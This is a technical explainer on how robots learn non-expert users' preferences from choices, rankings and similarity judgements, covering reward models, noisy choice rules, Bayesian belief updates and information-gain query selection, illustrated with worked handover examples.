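# How robots learn non-expert users' preferences from choices and similarity judgements, and what this asks of the user

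## What is a robot trying to learn when it asks a user to choose?

In preference learning, a robot that can already do a task learns how a person wants it done. The robot shows the person a few possible behaviours, the person picks a favourite or ranks them, and software turns the answer into a numerical model of that person's preferences. Researchers have applied the method to robot arms, simulated cars, walking exoskeletons and small social robots.

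In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people teach a JACO, a robot arm with six joints, how to pass them a cup, a marker or a spoon. Handovers differed in the object's height and orientation on arrival, and in the speed of the final approach. One user may want the cup as quickly as possible, while another prefers an arm that moves cautiously near their hands. Both kinds of handover deliver the cup, so the robot can't learn which one a user prefers from whether the handover succeeded.

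The same person may also want different things on different days. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a home robot that brings coffee to the table. The robot should carry a favourite mug low so that it doesn't break if dropped, but keep well clear of the table when steam from a meal interferes with its sensing. It should keep a full mug away from the laptop, but it can put a single espresso right beside the laptop to leave the rest of the table free. Some of the differences between these cases, such as which mug is the favourite, may not appear in the robot's sensor data.

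In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) assume that every behaviour on offer completes the task without error, so that users' answers express only taste. If some handovers dropped the cup, users would reject those, and it would be hard to infer from their choices what speed they prefer. The assumption is demanding because collecting a large set of behaviours that are both varied and successful is often difficult and expensive, as Dennler and colleagues acknowledge in the handover study.

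### From a cup to a set of numbers

A *behaviour*, or trajectory, is one complete thing the robot does, recorded as a sequence of states and actions:

$$\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$$

For the JACO arm, a state is the positions of the six joints, and an action is a change in those positions. Each handover has 50 states, so it is described by 300 numbers. Describing one behaviour of the simulated arm in *SIRL* takes 2,037 numbers, because its states also include the positions and rotations of objects.

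Few people have a preference about what a single joint does at a single step of a movement. They care about broader properties of the movement, and a *feature* is a number that describes one such property. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot carrying coffee: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. The full set of features is the robot's *representation*, or feature space. Engineers can write it by hand or have software learn it from data. In the handover study, a neural network compressed each of 1,000 sample handovers into four numbers, none of which had a name.

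The *reward function* is the robot's model of how much a given user likes each behaviour. Most of this work takes it to be a weighted sum,

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \cdots + w_d\phi_d(\xi),$$

where each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is the weight this user gives it. Take two features on a scale from 0 to 1, the speed of the final approach and the clearance from the user's body. A brisk handover scores 0.9 and 0.2, a careful one 0.3 and 0.8. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the brisk handover is worth 0.76 and the careful one 0.40. Swap the weights and the values become 0.34 and 0.70, so the order reverses. Weights can also be negative: a user who wants the espresso beside the laptop has a negative weight on distance from it.

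A weighted sum of features can express "fast is fine unless the cup is full" only if one feature already combines speed with fullness. The usual defence, which Dennler and colleagues give in the handover study, is that features can be as complex as one likes, so the sum can stay simple. That moves the difficulty to choosing the features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats this choice as critical to which reward functions a robot can learn.

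The user may not even have a reward function for the robot to find. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 141 papers, concede that a true one might not exist where judgements are subjective and possibly inconsistent, as in matters of aesthetics. It is safer to treat the weights as a summary that predicts a person's answers than as something that exists in the person's mind.

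To estimate the weights, the robot poses a *query*, which consists of a question and the behaviours that go with it. Those behaviours form the *menu*, usually of two to five, from which the user picks a favourite or which the user ranks. Participants in the handover study ranked menus of three, a size chosen to suit the limits of working memory. The software treats each answer as noisy evidence, on the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the behaviour with the highest reward.

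### Who counts as a non-expert

In this literature, a non-expert is someone who can judge a robot's behaviour by watching it but cannot write a reward function or steer an arm with many joints. The term describes only their knowledge of robotics, and they are still the sole authority on how the robot should deliver the cup.

Both missing skills are hard to acquire. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues) starts from the observation that people struggle to specify directly everything a robot should optimise, which is true of engineers as well. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) gives a more mechanical reason why steering is difficult. Anyone demonstrating a motion on such an arm must supply both the position of the hand and the configuration of the whole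 arm at every moment, consistently in space and time. A person who has never thought about where a robot's elbow should go must therefore keep deciding this throughout the motion.

### What each kind of answer demands

Choosing is one of several ways a user can teach a robot. The methods differ in what the user has to watch and produce, and in what ability they assume the user has.

| Input | The user first watches | The user produces | The method presupposes |
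|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing | A whole behaviour | Control of the arm from start to finish |
| Physical correction | One behaviour | A better arm position at one or more moments | An eye for the fault, a remedy, and the reach to apply it |
| Rating | One behaviour | A score or a thumbs-up | A scale that stays steady between behaviours |
| Language | One behaviour | A remark such as "slower near my hands" | Words for the problem, and software that can connect them to motion |
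| Choice | Two or more behaviours | The favourite | An ability to tell the options apart |
| Ranking | Several behaviours | A complete order | The same ability, across the whole menu |
| Similarity judgement | Three behaviours | The two most alike | A sense of which differences count |

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compares ways of teaching a robot by counting the responses a user can give. With four controls and ten time steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible demonstrations. To correct the robot, the user can intervene at any subset of the ten steps, which gives 1,024 options before the user decides what to change. Ranking three behaviours has six possible answers, and choosing between two behaviours has two.

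Choosing between two answers is easy, but each choice conveys little information. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, points out that light forms of feedback provide only a little information at a time, so the robot may need many more rounds of interaction than it would need demonstrations. A long series of questions can become impractical for an everyday user, even if each one is easy. The options offered can also leave the user with no useful answer. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, give the example of a warehouse robot that offers two equally bad ways to grasp an object. The teacher struggles to pick one and has no way to describe a good grasp.

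The claim that comparing is easier than scoring is partly an assumption, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* when they explain why comparisons are so common. Pressing a button takes little effort, but the judgement behind it may take a lot. Merker and colleagues call preference queries a low-effort channel, but they also stress that people cannot attend to every feature at once. For example, someone comparing two paths for a coffee mug may focus on a nearby laptop and not notice how close the mug came to a person.

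These inputs differ for the user, but the same mathematics can describe them all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all of them as choices, often implicit ones. Someone who pushes the arm away has chosen to push it rather than leave it alone, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. On this reading, picking from a menu is the case where the alternatives are explicit and few.

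### Which features matter, and how much

Suppose a user rejects a handover because the cup tilted and the coffee nearly spilled. If uprightness is among the robot's features, the robot gives it more weight. If it is not, the software can only attribute the rejection to the features it has. If the tilted cup also moved faster, for example, the estimate shifts towards a dislike of speed, and the robot slows down instead of keeping the cup level. More choices of the same kind will not fix this, because no setting of the weights can represent a missing feature.

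*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. People evaluate behaviour through their own representation of the task, while the robot interprets their answers through its representation, and where the two differ the robot can learn the wrong reward function. Features that don't matter to the user can also mislead the robot. The coffee scene of Merker and colleagues contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all irrelevant to the user. If the paths a user liked happened to run far from the apple, a system that tracks the apple may wrongly infer that the user prefers paths far from it.

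The robot therefore has to learn which features matter and how much weight this particular user gives each one. *SIRL* is based on the observation that features apply more widely than weights. Distance from the laptop matters to many people in many situations, but how much it matters depends on the user, the task and what is in the mug. A robot can learn the features once, perhaps from many people, and then learn only the weights for each new user.

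Choices mainly help the robot learn the weights. When a user picks the brisk handover over the careful one, the robot learns something about how they trade clearance for speed, provided that both are already features. Similarity judgements mainly help the robot learn the features themselves. A *similarity query* shows three behaviours and asks which two are most alike. In an example from *SIRL*, by Bobu and colleagues, the user pairs two mug paths that look dissimilar but both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. This indicates that height and distance from the laptop matter, and that other visible differences between the two paths do not. It doesn't show whether the user likes such paths.

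The division is not strict. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses preference answers to adjust the visual representation itself. Similarity judgements can also depend on how users weight features, and some participants in the *SIRL* user study struggled with these trade-offs. If paths A and B match in height while B and C match in distance from the laptop, the most similar pair depends on which feature matters more.

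Learning features also places a *burden* on the user, meaning the time, mental effort, physical effort and frustration that teaching involves. Similarity queries are a *proxy task*, meaning labelling work that helps the robot learn but is not the customisation the user came to do. Engineers can spare users this work by writing the features themselves, but they may leave out something that matters. They can also train a network on the robot's motions alone, which yields features that describe movement well but may mean nothing to a person. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of over 100 papers by Bobu and colleagues, concludes that better-structured representations always require more human effort, although designers can decide where that effort goes.

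### History and open tensions

Early work on this approach required less and less of the user. In 2013 Jain and colleagues taught a Baxter robot to move groceries at a checkout without requiring anyone to demonstrate an ideal motion. The robot ranked candidate trajectories by its current score, and the user either clicked on the first one that was better than the robot's top choice or moved a point on the path by hand while the arm compensated for its own weight. Each correction shifted the weights by the difference between the features of the improved trajectory and those of the original. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) reduced the user's part to comparing two trajectories. The system generated each pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018)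 added questions about features to the comparisons, and people preferred the result and reported a better experience of training the robot. In the handover study, the algorithm is also designed to improve the user's experience of teaching.

A robot learning a user's preferences has to balance how much it learns from the user against how much effort it asks of them. Researchers measure the value of a query by its *information gain*, the expected reduction, in bits, of the robot's uncertainty about the user's preferences. A demonstration may provide a lot of information but require more skill than the user has. Anyone can make a choice, but each choice provides little information, so the total effort depends on how many choices the robot needs and how hard each one is to make.

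Pursuing an accurate estimate can also reduce the progress a user sees. In simulations, where the true weights are known, researchers report an *alignment score*, the cosine similarity between estimated and true weights, with 1 as a perfect match. The user sees the handovers rather than this score, and the handovers that best refine the estimate may not be good ones. Dennler and colleagues argue in the handover study that a robot can come close to the right weights while still offering mediocre menus, which makes the user think that teaching has had no effect.

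A short menu is easy to answer but teaches the user little about what the robot can do. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler and colleagues) points out that much of the field assumes users already know this. The paper proposes *exploratory search*, in which users browse a large collection without a fixed goal to find out what exists and what they want. In its study, people designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot, either by choosing from menus of three or by browsing up to a hundred options at a time. The collection held 2,125 head movements, so a single menu showed about one in 700 of them.

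## How does one choice change the robot's estimate of what the user wants?

When a user picks the brisk handover from a menu of three, the robot gets only weak evidence about their weights, because people can misjudge, press the wrong button or change their minds. To estimate the weights from the answer, the software needs a rule for how likely each answer would be under each possible set of weights.

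The simplest rule assumes that the user never makes a mistake. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes this rule for a choice between two behaviours. If the user prefers the first, their weights must give it at least as high a reward as the second. After each answer, the robot eliminates all the weights that contradict it, and its estimate is the set of weights that remain. If the user answers wrongly even once, the robot discards the true weights and cannot recover them from later answers.

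### The noisy choice rule

Most systems use a more forgiving rule. Write the reward as $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, which is the weighted sum again, with $w$ the list of weights and $\Phi(\xi)$ the list of features. The chance that a user with weights $w$ picks behaviour $\xi_i$ from menu $Q$ is then

$$P(\xi_i \mid Q, w) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi_i))}{\sum_{\xi_j \in Q} \exp(R(\xi_j))}.$$

Under the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which roboticists also call Boltzmann rationality, behaviours with a higher reward are more likely to be chosen, but every behaviour on the menu has some chance. For two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking the first depends only on how far its reward exceeds the second's. The chance is 0.50 if the rewards are equal, 0.73 if the first is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

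Bayes' rule turns this around. If $b(w)$ is the robot's belief in a set of weights before the answer, its belief afterwards is

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid Q, w)\; b(w).$$

The software multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of the user's actual answer under those weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### One choice, worked through

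Suppose the robot describes each handover with two numbers, speed and clearance. Handover A is fast with little clearance (1, 0), B is slow with wide clearance (0, 1), and C is halfway between them (0.5, 0.5). The user's weights are either (2, 0), where only speed matters, or (0, 2), where only clearance matters, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 0.5.

| Handover | Reward if only speed matters | Chance of a pick | Reward if only clearance matters | Chance of a pick |
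|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

When the user picks A, the robot multiplies 0.50 by 0.67 for the first set of weights and 0.50 by 0.09 for the second, which gives about 0.333 and 0.045. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises its belief that the user cares about speed from 0.50 to about 0.88. If the user had picked C instead, both sets of weights would have given that answer the same chance, so the belief would have stayed at 0.50 and the user's effort would have been wasted. This is one reason why it matters how the robot selects the menu.

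If the user picked A again from the same menu, the belief would rise to 0.98, and if they then picked B, it would return to 0.88. Real systems consider far more than two sets of weights, usually by keeping a random sample of plausible ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used a sample of 100.

If we subtract 10 from every reward in the table, so that the user dislikes all three handovers, every exponential shrinks by the same factor. That factor cancels, so the chances don't change, and a pick of A still moves the belief to 0.88. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant shift. In their Gaussian-process work, Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero to deal with this, so a positive reward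 in such a model doesn't mean that the user approves. The robot can learn from a pick which of the options shown is best, but not whether that option is good, as when someone has to choose between a warehouse robot's two bad grasps.

### How far to trust an answer

The rule also depends on a noise parameter, $\beta$, which multiplies every reward before the exponential. At $\beta = 0$, the model user picks at random and the robot learns nothing from the answer. As $\beta$ grows, the model user becomes almost certain to pick the option with the highest reward. In the example, one pick of A moves the belief to 0.73 when $\beta$ is 0.5, to 0.88 when it is 1, and to 0.98 when it is 2. If the designer sets $\beta$ too high, the robot treats the user's mistakes as strong evidence, but a value that is too low makes the user answer more questions than necessary.

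Choices alone cannot determine $\beta$, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every weight. A careful user with mild preferences can therefore give the same answers as a careless user with strong ones. Researchers usually restrict either $\beta$ or the weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) caps the overall size of the weights at 1, while *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) treats $\beta$ as unknown and fixes it at 1 during learning. *Asking Easy Questions* also describes how to estimate $\beta$ together with the weights, which takes more computation.

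### Rankings and ties

In the handover study, Dennler and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks without replacement. The user picks a favourite from three options, then from the remaining two, and the software multiplies the probabilities of the two picks.

In the example, the order of the options strongly affects the robot's belief that the user cares only about speed. The ranking A, C, B raises this belief to 0.95. The ranking A, B, C raises it only to 0.73, less than picking A alone does, because someone who cares only about speed would seldom put B, the slowest handover, second. The ranking C, A, B raises it to 0.88, although picking C alone left it unchanged. The model assumes that people rank the remaining options as carefully as they choose the first.

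A user may also be unable to tell two options apart. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button to two-option menus, along with a number $\delta$, the minimum perceivable difference in reward. The chance of picking the first behaviour becomes

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1))},$$

with the matching formula for the second, and the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{About Equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\, P(\xi_1)\, P(\xi_2).$$

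At $\delta = 0$, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With $\delta = 1$, the value in their main simulations, a speed-minded user choosing between A and B picks A with probability 0.73, B with 0.05 and the button with 0.22. A pick of A now raises the robot's belief that the user is speed-minded to 0.94 instead of 0.88, because the user could have declined to choose. A tie doesn't help the robot distinguish the speed-minded user from the clearance-minded one, since both press the button equally often. It favours a third candidate with balanced weights (1, 1), for whom A and B are worth the same. If all three candidates start at 0.33, a tie raises the balanced one to 0.51.

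In simulation, the button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. It still helped when the robot had to estimate each user's $\delta$, although knowing $\delta$ helped more. But the simulated users answered according to the formula, and Bıyık and colleagues did not offer the button in their studies with real people, so these results don't show whether people press it consistently at one threshold.

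### When no weighted sum fits

If the user likes C best, no weights can express this, because C's reward is always exactly halfway between A's and B's. If the robot starts with the three candidates from the previous example and the user picks C ten times in a row, its belief in the balanced user rises from 0.33 to 0.92. But the balanced user's weights give all three handovers the same reward, so the robot has become confident in an estimate that doesn't capture the user's preference for C.

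Bıyık and colleagues designed a mini-golf task to test this weakness. A Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm, could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and each of ten users privately scored eight targets. A linear reward can only favour harder or softer shots and shots further left or right, so its best shot is always at the edge of the range, even if the user prefers a target in the middle. They replaced it with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar shots have similar rewards but otherwise lets the reward rise and fall across the range. After 15 questions for each method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of users' answers to test questions, and the linear model predicted 62%. Users rated the final shots 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear model.

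Each user answered only five test questions, and the researchers had chosen a task that a linear model could not represent. In simulations with a linear reward, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process could eventually match it. Adding features also makes the Gaussian process computationally heavy, so it suits problems that a few numbers can describe.

The other approach keeps the weighted sum and changes what goes into it. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* transforms a feature according to the situation before weighting it, so that closeness to a stove, for example, could count for more when the stove is hot. Software can also learn new features from data. While a feature is missing, further questions can make the estimate worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*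 (2022) simulated 500 users, who each gave one demonstration and ten preference answers. When the robot lacked one of the three relevant features, its performance fell as the answers came in. The paper's own method does not need a complete list of features, but the standard approach did as well or better when the list was complete.

### Preferences that change

The Bayesian update gives the first answer as much influence as the latest. Suppose a user picks A five times, then gets used to the robot, decides it comes too close, and picks B twice. The robot's belief that this user cares only about speed is still above 0.99.

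*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives a reason to expect such shifts. People may not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it, and someone meeting a new robot is in a similar position. The paper finds evidence that assuming fixed behaviour harms inference when the person is still learning, and proposes modelling the person as a learner. In several of its test domains, learners were more informative than people with settled habits, because changes in their behaviour ruled out rewards that steady behaviour could not.

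*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) is more sceptical that a person has one lasting reward function. It defines a person's reward function as whatever a good learning method would output for them in their current state of mind, so the same person may have several over time.

A simpler fix is to give older answers less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this for language models, using a discount factor in a Bradley–Terry model whose reward varies over time. If each new answer halves the influence of all earlier ones, the belief in the speed-minded user above drops to 0.12. But with that much discounting, the robot never has more than two answers' worth of evidence, however many questions the user has answered.

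### Preferences that go in a circle

A reward function gives each behaviour a single number, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *REBEL* (2024) names two sources of such intransitive preferences: pooling answers from different groups of people, and judging different pairs by different features. For example, a single user could judge one pair on speed, the next on noise and the third on clearance.

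Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such a case the software finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest overall to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Suppose a user follows the circle nine times in ten and the robot asks about all three pairs equally often. The closest fit gives A, B and C the same score, so the robot predicts a 50% chance of either choice on every pair, even though the user is highly predictable. If the robot asks about one pair much more often than the others, the model fits that pair more closely, and the estimate then depends on the robot's choice of questions as well as on the user.

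Besides ruling out circular preferences, the model requires the odds to multiply. If someone prefers A to C by three to one, and C to B by three to one, they must prefer A to B by nine to one. A user can have a clear order of preference and still break this rule.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives an example from assistive robotics. A user prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it startles them. The paper calls this preference intransitive and context-dependent, but the user's preferences don't form a cycle, and a reward function with an extra feature for "fast and silent" would capture them. Checking for such a missing feature is worthwhile before giving up on reward functions.

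When a user's preferences genuinely form a circle, the robot can model each comparison separately instead of forcing the answers into a single order. Label ranking does this, but it needs many answers. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the participants, ten adults with paralysis, completed about 41 before a 30-minute limit. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) instead collects separate comparisons for each criterion, such as comfort and speed. This addresses the cause of the circle when the user's criterion changes from pair to pair, provided that someone can name the criteria in advance.

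### Answers that depend on earlier answers

Multiplying the probabilities of successive answers is correct only if each answer depends solely on the current menu and the user's weights. Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Three picks of A in a row raise the robot's belief that the user is speed-minded above 0.99. If the user repeated the first pick only out of habit, the second and third picks added no evidence and the belief should have stayed at 0.88.

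Modelling the user as a learner accounts for one way in which answers depend on earlier questions, which is that earlier menus teach people what they like. *Asking Easy Questions* partly addresses repetition by letting the designer penalise a question more heavily the more similar questions the user has already seen. Neither approach estimates how much one answer depends on the previous one.

Study procedures can add to the problem. In *Asking Easy Questions*, the researchers had participants rank the features in plain language before the questions, to encourage consistent answers. Someone who has just ranked speed first may answer from that ranking instead of from the motions. Their answers would look less noisy but would be less independent of the ranking.

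### Similar options and overlooked features

In the choice rule, the user's errors depend only on the options' rewards, not on whether the options look alike, so near-duplicates in a menu distort the robot's estimate. If two near-copies of A are added to a menu of A and B, the user still faces one decision, between fast and wide. But choosing B now moves the robot's belief that the user is clearance-minded to 0.94 instead of 0.88, while choosing any of the fast handovers moves its belief that the user is speed-minded only to 0.77.

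*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people choosing routes around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good route went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard rule predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. The paper proposes dividing each option's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the options, so that three near-copies count roughly as one. This model predicted 47.5%, and the observed share was not significantly different. The result is good evidence against the standard rule but, with 37 people in the second group, weaker evidence that the replacement is exactly right.

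When twelve people demonstrated motions on a robot arm, the correction generally made inferences from a single demonstration more consistent, but it made them less consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations. It probably matters less for a menu of three deliberately different handovers than for demonstrations, where the alternatives form a continuum.

Users can also overlook a feature entirely. Merker and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model has no account of attention, and they replace the single $\beta$ with a separate one for every feature in every question:

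$$P(\xi_i \mid Q, w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(\xi_i)\Big).$$

If a feature's $\beta_l$ is zero, the user answers as though the feature did not exist. If it is zero for clearance in the A/B/C menu, the clearance-minded user has no basis for choosing and picks A one time in three. A pick of A then raises the belief in the speed-minded user to only 0.67. The robot assumes these values based on which features it has asked the user to watch. If the user ignores the request, the assumed values are wrong, which adds another source of error to the model.

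### Options the user never considered

The denominator of the choice rule sums over the options the user considered, and the robot may be wrong about which those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only bag they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger bag concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

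Even when the robot presents an explicit menu, a user may not look at every option. Suppose a user who cares about clearance sees only A and accepts it. Their choice gives no information about what they want, because they didn't compare A with anything. But the robot assumes they rejected B and C, so it wrongly raises its probability that they care about speed to 0.88.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated grid worlds containing lava to measure the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those they could consider, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers grouped the errors by how the two sets overlapped and which of them contained the best path. They then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that had the correct set.

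Median regret was zero for every kind of error, and expected regret is provably zero under certain symmetry conditions. Mean regret was highest when the set of paths the person chose from and the set the robot assumed each held paths that the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best path. It was 2.06 in that case, mostly because of a few instances of very high regret, against 0.23 for the next worst kind of error. In one illustration, the person chose the less bad of two bad paths, but that path was the longest in the robot's set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava.

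Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. They also propose that the robot check with the person when an answer looks implausible. They left both ideas for later work, and their experiments used demonstrations rather than menus. With a menu of videos, the interface could do part of this check automatically by recording which videos the user played. If a user watched only A and C and then picked C, the robot should assign a probability of 0.73 to the user caring about clearance, but it stays at 0.50 if it also counts B as an option.

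## Which behaviours should the robot show so that answers are informative and easy?

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that clears plates from a table. It can reach for them at any speed from 0 to 10 m/s and doesn't know which speed its user prefers. In theory, the best first question is whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better, since either answer rules out half the range. But the user can't tell the two motions apart, so they guess, and the robot rules out half the range based on that guess.

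Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so most of these systems choose one question at a time. The software scores each candidate menu, the robot shows the highest-scoring one, and the software updates its belief from the user's answer before scoring the menus again. The methods below differ mainly in how they score menus and where they get the candidates.

### Volume removal

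The 2017 system of Sadigh and colleagues scored menus by *volume removal*. When the software updates its beliefs after an answer, they add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, and the missing amount is the volume that the answer removed. Let $\bar P(\xi_k)$ be the robot's prediction that the user will pick behaviour $\xi_k$, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. A pick of $\xi_k$ removes $1 - \bar P(\xi_k)$, so the expected removal is

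$$V(Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar P(\xi_k)\,\big(1 - \bar P(\xi_k)\big) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar P(\xi_k)^2.$$

The score is high when the robot cannot predict the answer, so a menu of $K$ identical behaviours gets the highest possible score, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. For any menu of $K$ behaviours, the probabilities add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least $1/K$, with equality only when the probabilities are all equal. The score therefore cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$. Identical behaviours have identical rewards under any weights, so the choice rule gives each of them a probability of exactly $1/K$, and the menu reaches this maximum.

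In the running example, a menu of three copies of the fast handover (A) scores 0.667, and a menu of A, the wide handover (B) and the halfway handover (C) scores 0.655.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the score having many local peaks, so that the optimiser usually stops at one of them before it finds the useless menu with the highest score. The "About Equal" button also helps. If the options are identical and $\delta$ is 1, the model user presses the button with probability 0.46 and picks each option with probability 0.27, so the three answers are not equally likely. In simulation, the button improved volume removal considerably, but volume removal still learned more slowly than the method Bıyık and colleagues proposed instead.

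### Information gain

That method scores a menu by its information gain, an older idea from active learning. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief split 0.88 to 0.12 has an entropy of 0.53 bits. If $q$ is the user's answer, the information gain of a menu is the entropy of the robot's belief before the answer minus the entropy it expects afterwards:

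$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q, Q)\big].$$

Bayes' rule gives a second way to write the same quantity. Information gain is the average of $\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid q, Q)}{P(w)}$, and Bayes' rule makes that fraction equal to $\frac{P(q \mid w, Q)}{P(q \mid Q)}$. Averaging the logarithm of the new fraction gives

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

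The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the user's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew the user's weights. A menu scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the user would give it reliably. The formula needs no separate bonus for easy questions because unreliable answers are less informative.

In the plates example, suppose that a user's reward falls by 1 for every m/s between the robot's speed and their ideal speed. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s gives the robot 0.007 bits of information, while asking about 2.5 and 7.5 m/s gives it 0.74 bits. Both questions divide the range at 5 m/s, and the robot is equally unsure of the answer to each, but most users have a clear preference between the second pair of speeds.

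The next table applies both scores to the handovers. The robot assigns equal probability to a user who cares only about speed and one who cares only about clearance. The near-copy of A has a speed of 0.9 and a clearance of 0.1.

| Menu | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
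| A, B and C | 1.56 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.655 |
| A and its near-copy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| A and A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. Information gain scores the pair of A and B far above the other two pairs, and it gives the menu a lower score when C is added. Both kinds of user pick C about a quarter of the time, and the robot learns nothing when they do. The rest of the time the answer gives 0.47 bits, as it did without C.

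Dennler and colleagues interpret the two terms geometrically for rewards that are weighted sums. The robot is most uncertain when all the options have the same reward under its current estimate, so their features lie on a plane at right angles to the estimated weights. The user is least uncertain when the options are far apart. The robot therefore looks for widely spaced options on that plane. In the example, the robot's average estimate is (1, 1). A and B tie under this estimate and are also the two handovers furthest apart. Late in learning, when the estimate is good, options that tie under it tend to be mediocre, which creates a different problem for the user.

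### Did people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated users with random weights, in four tasks: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a machine that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a reaching task for a Fetch arm. All menus had two options. In all four tasks, information gain needed fewer questions than volume removal to bring the estimated weights close to the true ones, with or without the "About Equal" button. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially in the first few questions, when a wrong answer can misdirect later questions. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than menus picked at random.

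The simulated users answered according to the same choice rule that the robot used to select its questions, which favours a method that relies on this rule. The studies with people are therefore better evidence. Fifteen participants compared motions in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve compared motions of a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

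After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, though not on the Fetch, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. At the end of those two simulated tasks, they saw one motion optimised for each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one learned from information-gain questions.

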